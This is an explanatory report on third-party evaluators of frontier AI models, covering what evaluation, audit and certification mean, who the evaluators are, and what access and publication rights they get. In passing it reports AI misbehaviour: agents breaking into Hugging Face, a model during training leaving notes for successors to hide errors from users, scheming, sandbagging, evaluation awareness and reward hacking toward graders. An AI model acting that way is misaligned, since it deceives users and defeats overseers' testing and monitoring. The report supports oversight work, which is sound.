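# Third-party evaluators of AI models: who they are, what they can see, and how they could be accredited

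## What is a third-party evaluator, and how does it differ from an auditor or a certifier?

A third-party evaluator of AI is an organisation that tests an AI company's models or examines its safety practices, and is neither part of that company nor one of its customers. Companies that train AI models are called developers. This report mostly concerns the few developers that train the most capable models, known as frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One evaluator, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is a Californian non-profit that studies how far models can act on their own. Another, the AI Security Institute, is part of the British government and tests, among other things, whether a model can break into a computer network.

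People use "evaluator", "auditor" and "assessor" loosely. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that promises work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as if the two were interchangeable. In older industries these are separate jobs that produce separate documents, and a reader who confuses them will overrate what anyone has established about a model.

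### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

Developers test their own models and usually publish some results in a "system card" at release, but outsiders can do little with those results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper that argues for an auditing profession, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or shows whether the result holds under other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. If a system card reports that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking problems, for example, a reader can't tell from that number whether the model is mediocre at hacking or the testers gave it only one attempt and poor tools.

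Developers also have an incentive to ship, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early, as well as the groupthink of people who work closely together. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence, said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

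A developer's bias can also lead it to overstate its model's dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. About 50 companies got access, according to the news site The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics suspected exaggeration, and that some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. A claim that a product is frighteningly powerful is also good advertising, so someone other than Anthropic had to run the model to settle the matter.

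The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, points out in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that internal teams know their own systems best, and that outside work complements theirs without replacing it. Brundage and colleagues largely agree. The company has access but lacks credibility, and outsiders tend to have the opposite problem.

### First, second and third parties

The phrase "third party" comes from the testing of ordinary goods and services. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the vocabulary of that trade, sorts assessments by who performs them:

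- In a first-party assessment, the provider of a thing checks it.
- In a second-party assessment, somebody with a user's interest in the thing checks it, typically a buyer.
- In a third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

When Anthropic tests its own model, Mythos, it does first-party evaluation. A bank that tries out the model before buying it does second-party evaluation, and an outside institute with no stake in using the model does third-party evaluation.

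Under a note in the standard, however, an external body's work still counts as first-party if the body acts on behalf of the provider and under its control, as when a consultant carries out a company's internal audits. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, includes under "third-party assessment" a function it calls supplementation, in which outsiders provide a developer with extra staff or specialist knowledge. A firm that supplies biologists to run tests that the developer designed and directs would probably be a first party in ISO's sense, even if the developer calls it a third party in the system card.

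Control also comes in degrees, and the standard has no scale for them. METR (2026) ran its own suite of software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but its report opens with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR was a third party while it tested the model, but its status when it published the report is less clear.

Government bodies are also hard to classify. ISO/IEC classes regulators and government purchasers as second parties because it considers them representatives of users. The AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator, describes its own work as third-party evaluation, and the AI field generally follows that usage.

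### What an evaluation involves

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the AI Security Institute in late 2024, describes the institute's method. Evaluators start with a route to harm, such as an attack on a company network, and build tasks that stand in for the steps along it. They then try to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, connect the model to software tools, and sometimes train it further on similar problems. They also try to obtain a version without safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. They keep the practice tasks separate from the test tasks, since elicitation would otherwise inflate the score. Some tasks, such as retrieving a hidden string of text, can be scored automatically, while others need human experts or a second AI model with a marking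 guide. To interpret the score, evaluators need a baseline, such as how human experts or earlier models did on the same tasks, and an argument connecting the tasks to the real world. This last step involves more judgment than a reader might infer from the numbers. METR warned that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on choices it made in processing the data.

### One model, four kinds of examination

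Four organisations could each address the worry about Mythos and cyberattacks, but they would be answering different questions.

| Activity | Who does it | Against what criterion | What document results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | An outside testing body | None that the model must pass; the tasks measure how far it gets | A report of scores, with their limits |
| Audit | An auditor with access to the developer's records and staff | A claim the developer has made, or a rule it must follow | An opinion on whether the claim is true or the developer met the rule |
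| Certification | A certification firm | A published standard | A certificate |
| Accreditation | A higher body, often a national one | Requirements for certifiers or testers | A formal finding that the certifier or tester is competent and impartial |

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model must find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. The harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next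 best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part that involves ordinary office computers, so the failure showed little about its skill with the equipment.

From this the institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It did not claim more than that, because its simulated networks had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result was also soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), published in May, gives the institute's figures for a newer version of Mythos, which solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. An evaluation covers one version of a model under one set of conditions.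 The April report also has no pass mark. The Decoder thought the results at least partly supported Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, but that was its own inference from the scores.

ISO/IEC defines an audit as obtaining information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils requirements set beforehand. Brundage and colleagues also include checking a company's own statements, and they want auditors of frontier developers to see non-public material. If Anthropic stated that only approved organisations can use Mythos, for example, an auditor would read the access logs and contracts, interview the staff who grant access, and give an opinion on whether the statement is true. The auditor might never test the model's hacking ability, and the developer could pass however capable the model was, because this audit concerns who can use it. Auditing and evaluation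 can overlap, though. If the claim were that safeguards block malicious requests, the auditor would need somebody to evaluate the safeguards by attacking them.

None of the examples here is a public audit of Mythos in this sense, but METR has done something close to an audit on another subject. A risk report is a developer's published account of the dangers of its models, with supporting evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating AI research and gave its opinion on whether the argument held. It then updated the review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions. METR calls this an external review. It had no agreed standard to apply, so it could judge the report only on the quality of its reasoning.

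Certification needs such a standard. ISO/IEC defines it as a third party's statement that a thing meets specified requirements, and calls a provider's own statement about its product a "declaration". Anthropic (2025) announced that the firm Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for "AI management systems", which are the policies, assigned roles and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI work. The certificate predates Mythos by fifteen months and covers Anthropic's management, so it does not show what any model can do to a network. A certificate for the model itself would require agreement on how much hacking ability is too much and how to measure it. The Frontier Model Forum noted in August 2025 that technical standards for frontier capability evaluations did not exist, and the AI Security Institute had earlier judged the science too young for evaluators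 to certify a system as safe.

ISO/IEC reserves the word "accreditation" for a finding that assessors are competent, impartial and consistent in their work. The American ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited Schellman, and its requirements include a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for firms that certify AI management systems. A certifier can hold several accreditations for the same work, and BSI (2026) reports having them from American, British and Dutch bodies. These accreditations cover assessors of management systems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending the creation of an accreditation programme for those who would audit frontier developers in depth.

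### From a trial with GPT-4 to desks inside the companies

METR, the oldest of the specialist evaluators, began with one person, Beth Barnes. According to a 2024 TIME profile, she left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop these tests. METR was first called ARC Evals, after its parent, the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI gave the group early access to several versions of GPT-4, and in March 2023 the group published an account of its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It was investigating whether a model could gather money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and cope with obstacles. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls this "autonomous replication and adaptation". The researchers thought it highly unlikely that casual users of those models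 could come close to it without training them further.

People read more into the trial than it could support. Some took METR for an auditor, and METR issued a correction saying that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything and that nobody should consider GPT-4 or Claude audited. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally expected its findings to affect the decision to release. Its access was also limited, because the testers could not train GPT-4 further and never had the final version that OpenAI released. Better test questions would not have solved these problems, and METR's policy director, Chris Painter, was not confident in the questions either, telling TIME,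 "The evals are not ready."

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, several leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include pledges to support third-party evaluation and outside attacks on their models' safeguards, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). By the end of that year, the British institute was testing some models before release. METR, meanwhile, moved from testing models towards reviewing what developers wrote about them. Its publication list includes reviews, in October 2025 and March 2026, of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. It also includes a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

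The arrangement changed again in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent observers evaluate the company's most powerful models. Six days later Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as a partner, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. This began embedded assessment, in which outside staff work within the developer's offices and systems. Six METR employees began embedded work at Anthropic in October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports, and in November OpenAI named METR and three other organisations as its embedded assessors.

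Embedding makes evaluators harder to distinguish from auditors. Anthropic wants its embedded evaluators to test models and to "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments", a phrase quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Checking commitments is an auditor's work, and auditors in other industries follow common standards. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR embedded evaluation has no such standards yet, and that the company expected to help work out best practice as it went along.

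## Who tests AI models from outside the companies that build them?

Few organisations can test a frontier model in depth, as the Frontier Model Forum observed in 2025, and most of them specialise in one kind of danger. Some are research groups funded mainly by donations, some are government institutes, and the rest are companies.

### Research groups

METR now studies AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known measurement is the "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports METR's finding that the length of task AI systems could complete had doubled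 about every seven months over six years. METR also looks at whether agents would do things nobody intended, and whether anyone would notice. For a risk assessment in early 2026, it set eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that the developer or user did not intend. Its *Scheming research* lists a 2024 experiment in which several of six frontier models proved capable of scheming when their instructions pushed them strongly towards a goal. A scheming model might also deliberately do badly when it detects a test, which testers call sandbagging, and the score alone would not reveal this. Several outside organisations could therefore read GPT-5's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening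 our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

The Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, measures how well a model can diagnose problems in laboratory procedures, often using both text and images. The questions draw on practical knowledge that people rarely write down. Epoch AI notes that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A model can therefore outscore the experts and still get most of the questions wrong.

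RAND, a much older and larger research nonprofit, also works on misuse. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, committed about $38 million to a joint programme between RAND and METR. According to RAND (2024), RAND would contribute its expertise on misuse and METR its expertise on autonomy.

### Government institutes

The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), focus on dangers to national security. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI has tested the company's models for their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology.

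The two institutes first tested a model together in November 2024, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. It fell short of human experts on biological research questions, except in some cases where the testers gave it specialist software. Seventeen months later, Mythos was solving most of the British institute's expert-level cyber exercises.

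Governments have access to classified information, an advantage that nonprofits can't gain by raising money. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly helpful in classified areas, where a developer may lack the data to write a proper test. A company can't easily check whether its model can provide dangerous information about weapons if the company isn't allowed to see that information.

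### Companies

Vals AI is a start-up that builds standard sets of test tasks (benchmarks) for particular industries. Businesses use its results to choose between models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have cited them in documents released with their models, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Vals AI argues that models now outgrow a benchmark within months, that test questions leak into training data, and that developers write or run many of the newer benchmarks themselves. Much of its work measures how useful a model is, so its growth adds less to testing for dangers than the headlines might suggest.

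Scale AI, better known for supplying training data, also runs evaluations through its research arm, Scale Labs. Faculty is Accenture's specialist AI business. Goodfire sells tools for interpretability, the study of models' internal computations. Irregular, a cybersecurity firm, tests models' ability to hack.

Several of these organisations have taken on work at Anthropic or OpenAI since September 2026. The table draws on Reuters for Anthropic and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* for OpenAI.

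| Evaluator | Kind of organisation | Developer | Assignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Nonprofit | Anthropic | Assessing risks, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff |
| METR | Nonprofit | OpenAI | Two assessments, of alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and of monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) |
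| Apollo Research | Research group | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | OpenAI | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |
| Goodfire | Company | OpenAI | Examining models during training, to find faults |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Anthropic | Reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report |
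| Faculty | Part of Accenture | Anthropic | Attacking safeguards, and testing whether models behave as intended |

Apollo's assignment shows how an evaluator can break a vague worry into claims it can check. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, divides the work into four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Each later claim offers some protection if an earlier one fails. If training did reward subversion, for example, the tests might still expose it. Apollo has six people and four months for the pilot.

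### Three reasons to bring in outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments by three purposes: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. OpenAI's account of its outside testing includes a case that fits each.

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's work. They may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or assess whether the results support the conclusion that the model is safe. OpenAI wanted this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. An attacker might train it further to make it good at hacking or biology, so OpenAI tried this itself to see how bad the worst case was. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI instead spent several weeks showing its methods and results to outside assessors, including METR, and changed the experiment in response. It also published which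 recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. The Forum concedes that reading about a test will not reveal mistakes in how the developer ran it.

Robustness means that outsiders test the model with their own methods. For GPT-5, these included METR's time horizon and SecureBio's virology test. The Forum also counts attacks on a model's safeguards as robustness testing. Two teams reaching the same conclusion with different methods is better evidence than one team reaching it twice, but the Forum warns that outsiders' methods vary in quality and that their results are hard to compare.

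In supplementation, outsiders lend a company extra expertise. OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a version of its model that refuses nothing and asked them to try their own biological scenarios. The specialists then scored how much the model's advice would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Goodfire's assignment seems to belong here too, since ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

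A developer can truthfully say that "external experts" took part in all three. But outsiders choose both the question and the method only under robustness, so a reader of a system card should check which kind of help the developer got.

### What a laboratory trial adds

Until 2025, developers could argue that their models posed no great biological danger because they did worse than experts on written tests. That argument no longer worked after OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a researcher's essay for METR (2026). It was still unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do anything in a real laboratory. Researchers call the difference that AI makes to a person's performance "uplift".

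*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, measured uplift directly. In the summer of 2025, Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the ordinary internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters turned off. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI.

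The participants worked alone on five standard tasks, three of which together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who marked their samples did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%). That difference just missed statistical significance across all participants, but it was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions. People with AI were also more likely to reach each of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except one.

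Nine successes in total are too few to support a firm conclusion. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large effect, such as a fivefold one, unlikely for those beginners and models, but they don't show that AI was useless.

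Participants' habits may explain part of the result. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if the difficulty lies in handling equipment. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. The models often gave wrong answers in one task. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to spot an error or ask a good follow-up question.

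A second experiment, also published in February 2026, had very different results. Scale Labs, SecureBio and university researchers gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI as without, and that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. On SecureBio's virology test, beginners with AI scored 27.7% and those without it scored 5.1%. According to Scale Labs, the beginners with AI did better than trained experts on several of the benchmarks.

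The computer study and the laboratory trial measured different skills, and a person making a virus would need both. The computer study alone would suggest that AI gives beginners the skills of a virologist, while the trial alone might suggest that AI makes little difference. The trial could also understate the danger, because people may get better at using AI and others may build tools around the models. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

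Trials like this are slow. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to the essay for METR, whose writer helped run it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and its results describe models that are now well over a year old. The essay proposes a trial about every six months, covering several models at once, with cheaper written tests in between. That would work only if a developer can still restrict a model after release, which it can't do for copies people have already downloaded.

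### Specialists in hacking

Hacking is easier to test realistically, because attacks on computer networks happen on computers anyway. The British institute needed no recruits or laboratory, so it could retest Mythos on its simulated corporate network within about a month. The Frontier Model Forum questions whether capture-the-flag exercises measure the ability to attack or only the ability to solve puzzles. A simulated network addresses this doubt because the model has to find its own way from one step to the next.

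Developers also use private firms for this work. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, among the outside testers that had received both early versions of o3 and the candidates for final release. Irregular has since published an assessment of GPT-5. OpenAI gave cybersecurity testers versions of that model with and without safeguards.

Security specialists can also find faults in the product around a model. In 2025 a CAISI team examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown weaknesses that could have let an attacker take control of a session. OpenAI reports that the team at first thought nobody could exploit them, but changed its mind after combining ordinary hacking techniques with an attack on the AI agent itself, which required people who understood both.

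### How small the field is

METR, probably the most prominent evaluator, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars, according to CNBC (2026). Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability programme at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the evaluation sector was "not robust enough right now".

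METR announced in its August 2026 *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. Still, METR (2025) had hoped for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, so it has raised far more than it was asking for.

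Staff are harder to find than funding. In September 2026, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having the money, according to Business Standard. METR competes with AI developers for the same people, and Barnes has described the developers' pay as "skyrocketing". The Frontier Model Forum finds the shortage worst among people who understand both AI and a field such as biology or cybersecurity.

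Small evaluators must also protect what developers show them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the other they probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation of under 50 people that handles unreleased models is an attractive target, and assigning engineers to security leaves fewer for testing.

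When Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-level access in October, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responded that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that large banks get teams of resident examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He has a point, but the gap between evaluators and developers is smaller than headcount suggests, because most of a developer's employees do work that no evaluator needs to repeat, and evaluators can share tools. METR has released its software for running evaluations at scale, and at least one government unit uses it.

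The field is also smaller than the list of evaluators makes it look, because the same organisations are involved in several evaluations. SecureBio wrote the virology test that OpenAI uses, helped run the Scale study and is now reviewing Anthropic's risk report. A METR researcher was a senior author of the Active Site trial. METR has six people at Anthropic, more than a tenth of its full-time staff, and also has two assessments to carry out at OpenAI. NPR reports that Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the same White House accord. If they want experienced evaluators, they will mostly have to ask the same few organisations.

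## How much can outside evaluators see, and what may they publish?

At Anthropic, METR has nearly as much access as an employee, while at OpenAI it mainly studies one large training run. An evaluator can conclude only as much as its access allows, and its contract limits how much of that it can publish.

### What each kind of access is good for

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators need more than "black-box" access, which only lets them send a model questions and read its answers. "White-box" access extends to the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers how the company built and uses the model, including training data, code and internal test results. In practice, developers divide access more finely than these three categories.

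Anyone can test a released model through its public interface without the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations of Chinese models that METR ran with no company involvement. If a model completes a task, the evaluator knows it can, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model may have refused, the company may have put a filter in front of it, or the tester may have given it poor instructions. These tests also come too late to affect the release, and they don't cover models the company uses only internally.

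Evaluators can avoid refusals by testing a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI calls such versions "helpful-only" models and trains them further to answer any request, however harmful. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of virology problems with its safeguards on and 60% with them off. An evaluator who tests both versions then knows that the public is relying on the safeguards, and that somebody should attack them to see if they hold. An evaluator with only the safeguarded version couldn't tell whether the 5% reflected strong safeguards or a lack of knowledge. However, the helpful-only version is a poor guide to how the released model behaves, because the extra training changed its behaviour.

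An evaluator who can read a model's raw reasoning text, or chain of thought, can check it for sandbagging. Some testers of GPT-5 had this access, but companies often show users only a summary. Reasoning that shows sandbagging is better evidence than reasoning that shows none, because a model may not write down everything that influences its answer.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. METR's testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says they needed to in order to judge the model's dangerous abilities reliably. A model may do badly at a task only because it has had little training on it, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can fix that. Someone who stole the model could also fine-tune it. An evaluator who can't fine-tune can report what the model does as supplied, but not what it might do after an attacker had trained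 it further.

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. These internals include the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the activations, which are the values the model computes from the weights as it handles an input. Researchers can look for a pattern of activations that appears when the model treats its situation as a test, then suppress the pattern and run the test again. If the model behaves worse the second time, its good behaviour the first time partly depended on recognising the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) includes this "evaluation awareness" among three reasons why tests of the final model aren't enough. Casper and colleagues add that this white-box access also permits stronger attacks on a model. But the methods for studying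 activations are immature, and researchers who find nothing may have looked for the wrong pattern.

Training records show where a behaviour came from. OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who tested only the finished model might have missed this. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets it see the results of reinforcement learning, including the available reasoning and the model's rewards, and query checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Apollo can therefore give the same test to a series of checkpoints, see when a behaviour appears, and check whether the training was rewarding it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded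 Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint research in which, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured what their grader preferred over what users asked for.

It also matters when evaluators get access. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst outcomes, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successor, could happen inside a company long before a release.

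The last kind of access is to the company itself, through its documents and staff. Apollo points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Testing the model won't show whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs the model, or what staff do when the monitoring flags something. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR read internal documents, got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. For a later report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Interviews are particularly useful for finding out which documents to ask for. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety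 group Nightingale, told NPR. But evaluators still have to check what employees tell them against records.

An evaluator also needs enough time to use its access. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days in total at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

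### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third, which adds employee-like access.

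OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each of its four assessors within a common set of protocols. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers topics including a secure working environment, conversations with employees, publication and disputes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of a single agreement.

The table draws on these documents, on Reuters and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* for Anthropic, and on NPR, thezvi, UA.News and Mother Jones for OpenAI. A dash means the sources give no specific term.

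| Evaluator | Duration | Staff | Models and material | Conversations with employees | Redaction | Right to describe limits | Escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | — | — | Narrow scope; for SecureBio, one chapter of a risk report | — | Anthropic must approve publication | — | — |
| Anthropic, second tier | — | — | More information than in the first tier | — | Allowed, but no approval needed | Can challenge redactions in public | — |
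| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | — | Six | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Can challenge redactions in public | — |
| OpenAI: Apollo | Four months | Six | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest names | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes | Common protocol |
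| OpenAI: METR | — | — | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | — | Confidential information | — | Common protocol |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks | OpenAI approves each person | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Yes, including refused requests | Up to executives and a board committee |
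| OpenAI: Goodfire | — | Interpretability researchers | Model internals during training | — | Confidential information | — | Common protocol |

METR's access at Anthropic is the most extensive. Its six staff there have desks, company hardware and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encourages employees to treat them like colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned models. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (internal design).

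OpenAI controls conversations much more tightly. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised. If another employee approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, Boise State Public Radio reports. Formal conversations are recorded, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Employees who know something awkward therefore have good reason not to tell an assessor.

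The agreement also limits what Apollo can publish from the things it hears. If an engineer mentions that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It must either establish the fact independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement confirming it, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit, since it keeps office gossip from being reported as fact. But if the logs are outside Apollo's agreed access, OpenAI's refusal would keep the incident itself out of the report.

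Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the clearest procedure for disputes. Transluce first takes a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. OpenAI still decides, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI approved or declined.

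### From approval to redaction

A year earlier, evaluators had much weaker publication rights. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, which the company said was to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contracts treated all output from unreleased models as confidential. One excerpt made the terms of the agreement confidential too, so a tester bound by it could not freely tell readers about its restrictions.

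METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a similar arrangement. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and a good deal of non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report, the company approved what METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol also needed OpenAI's approval.

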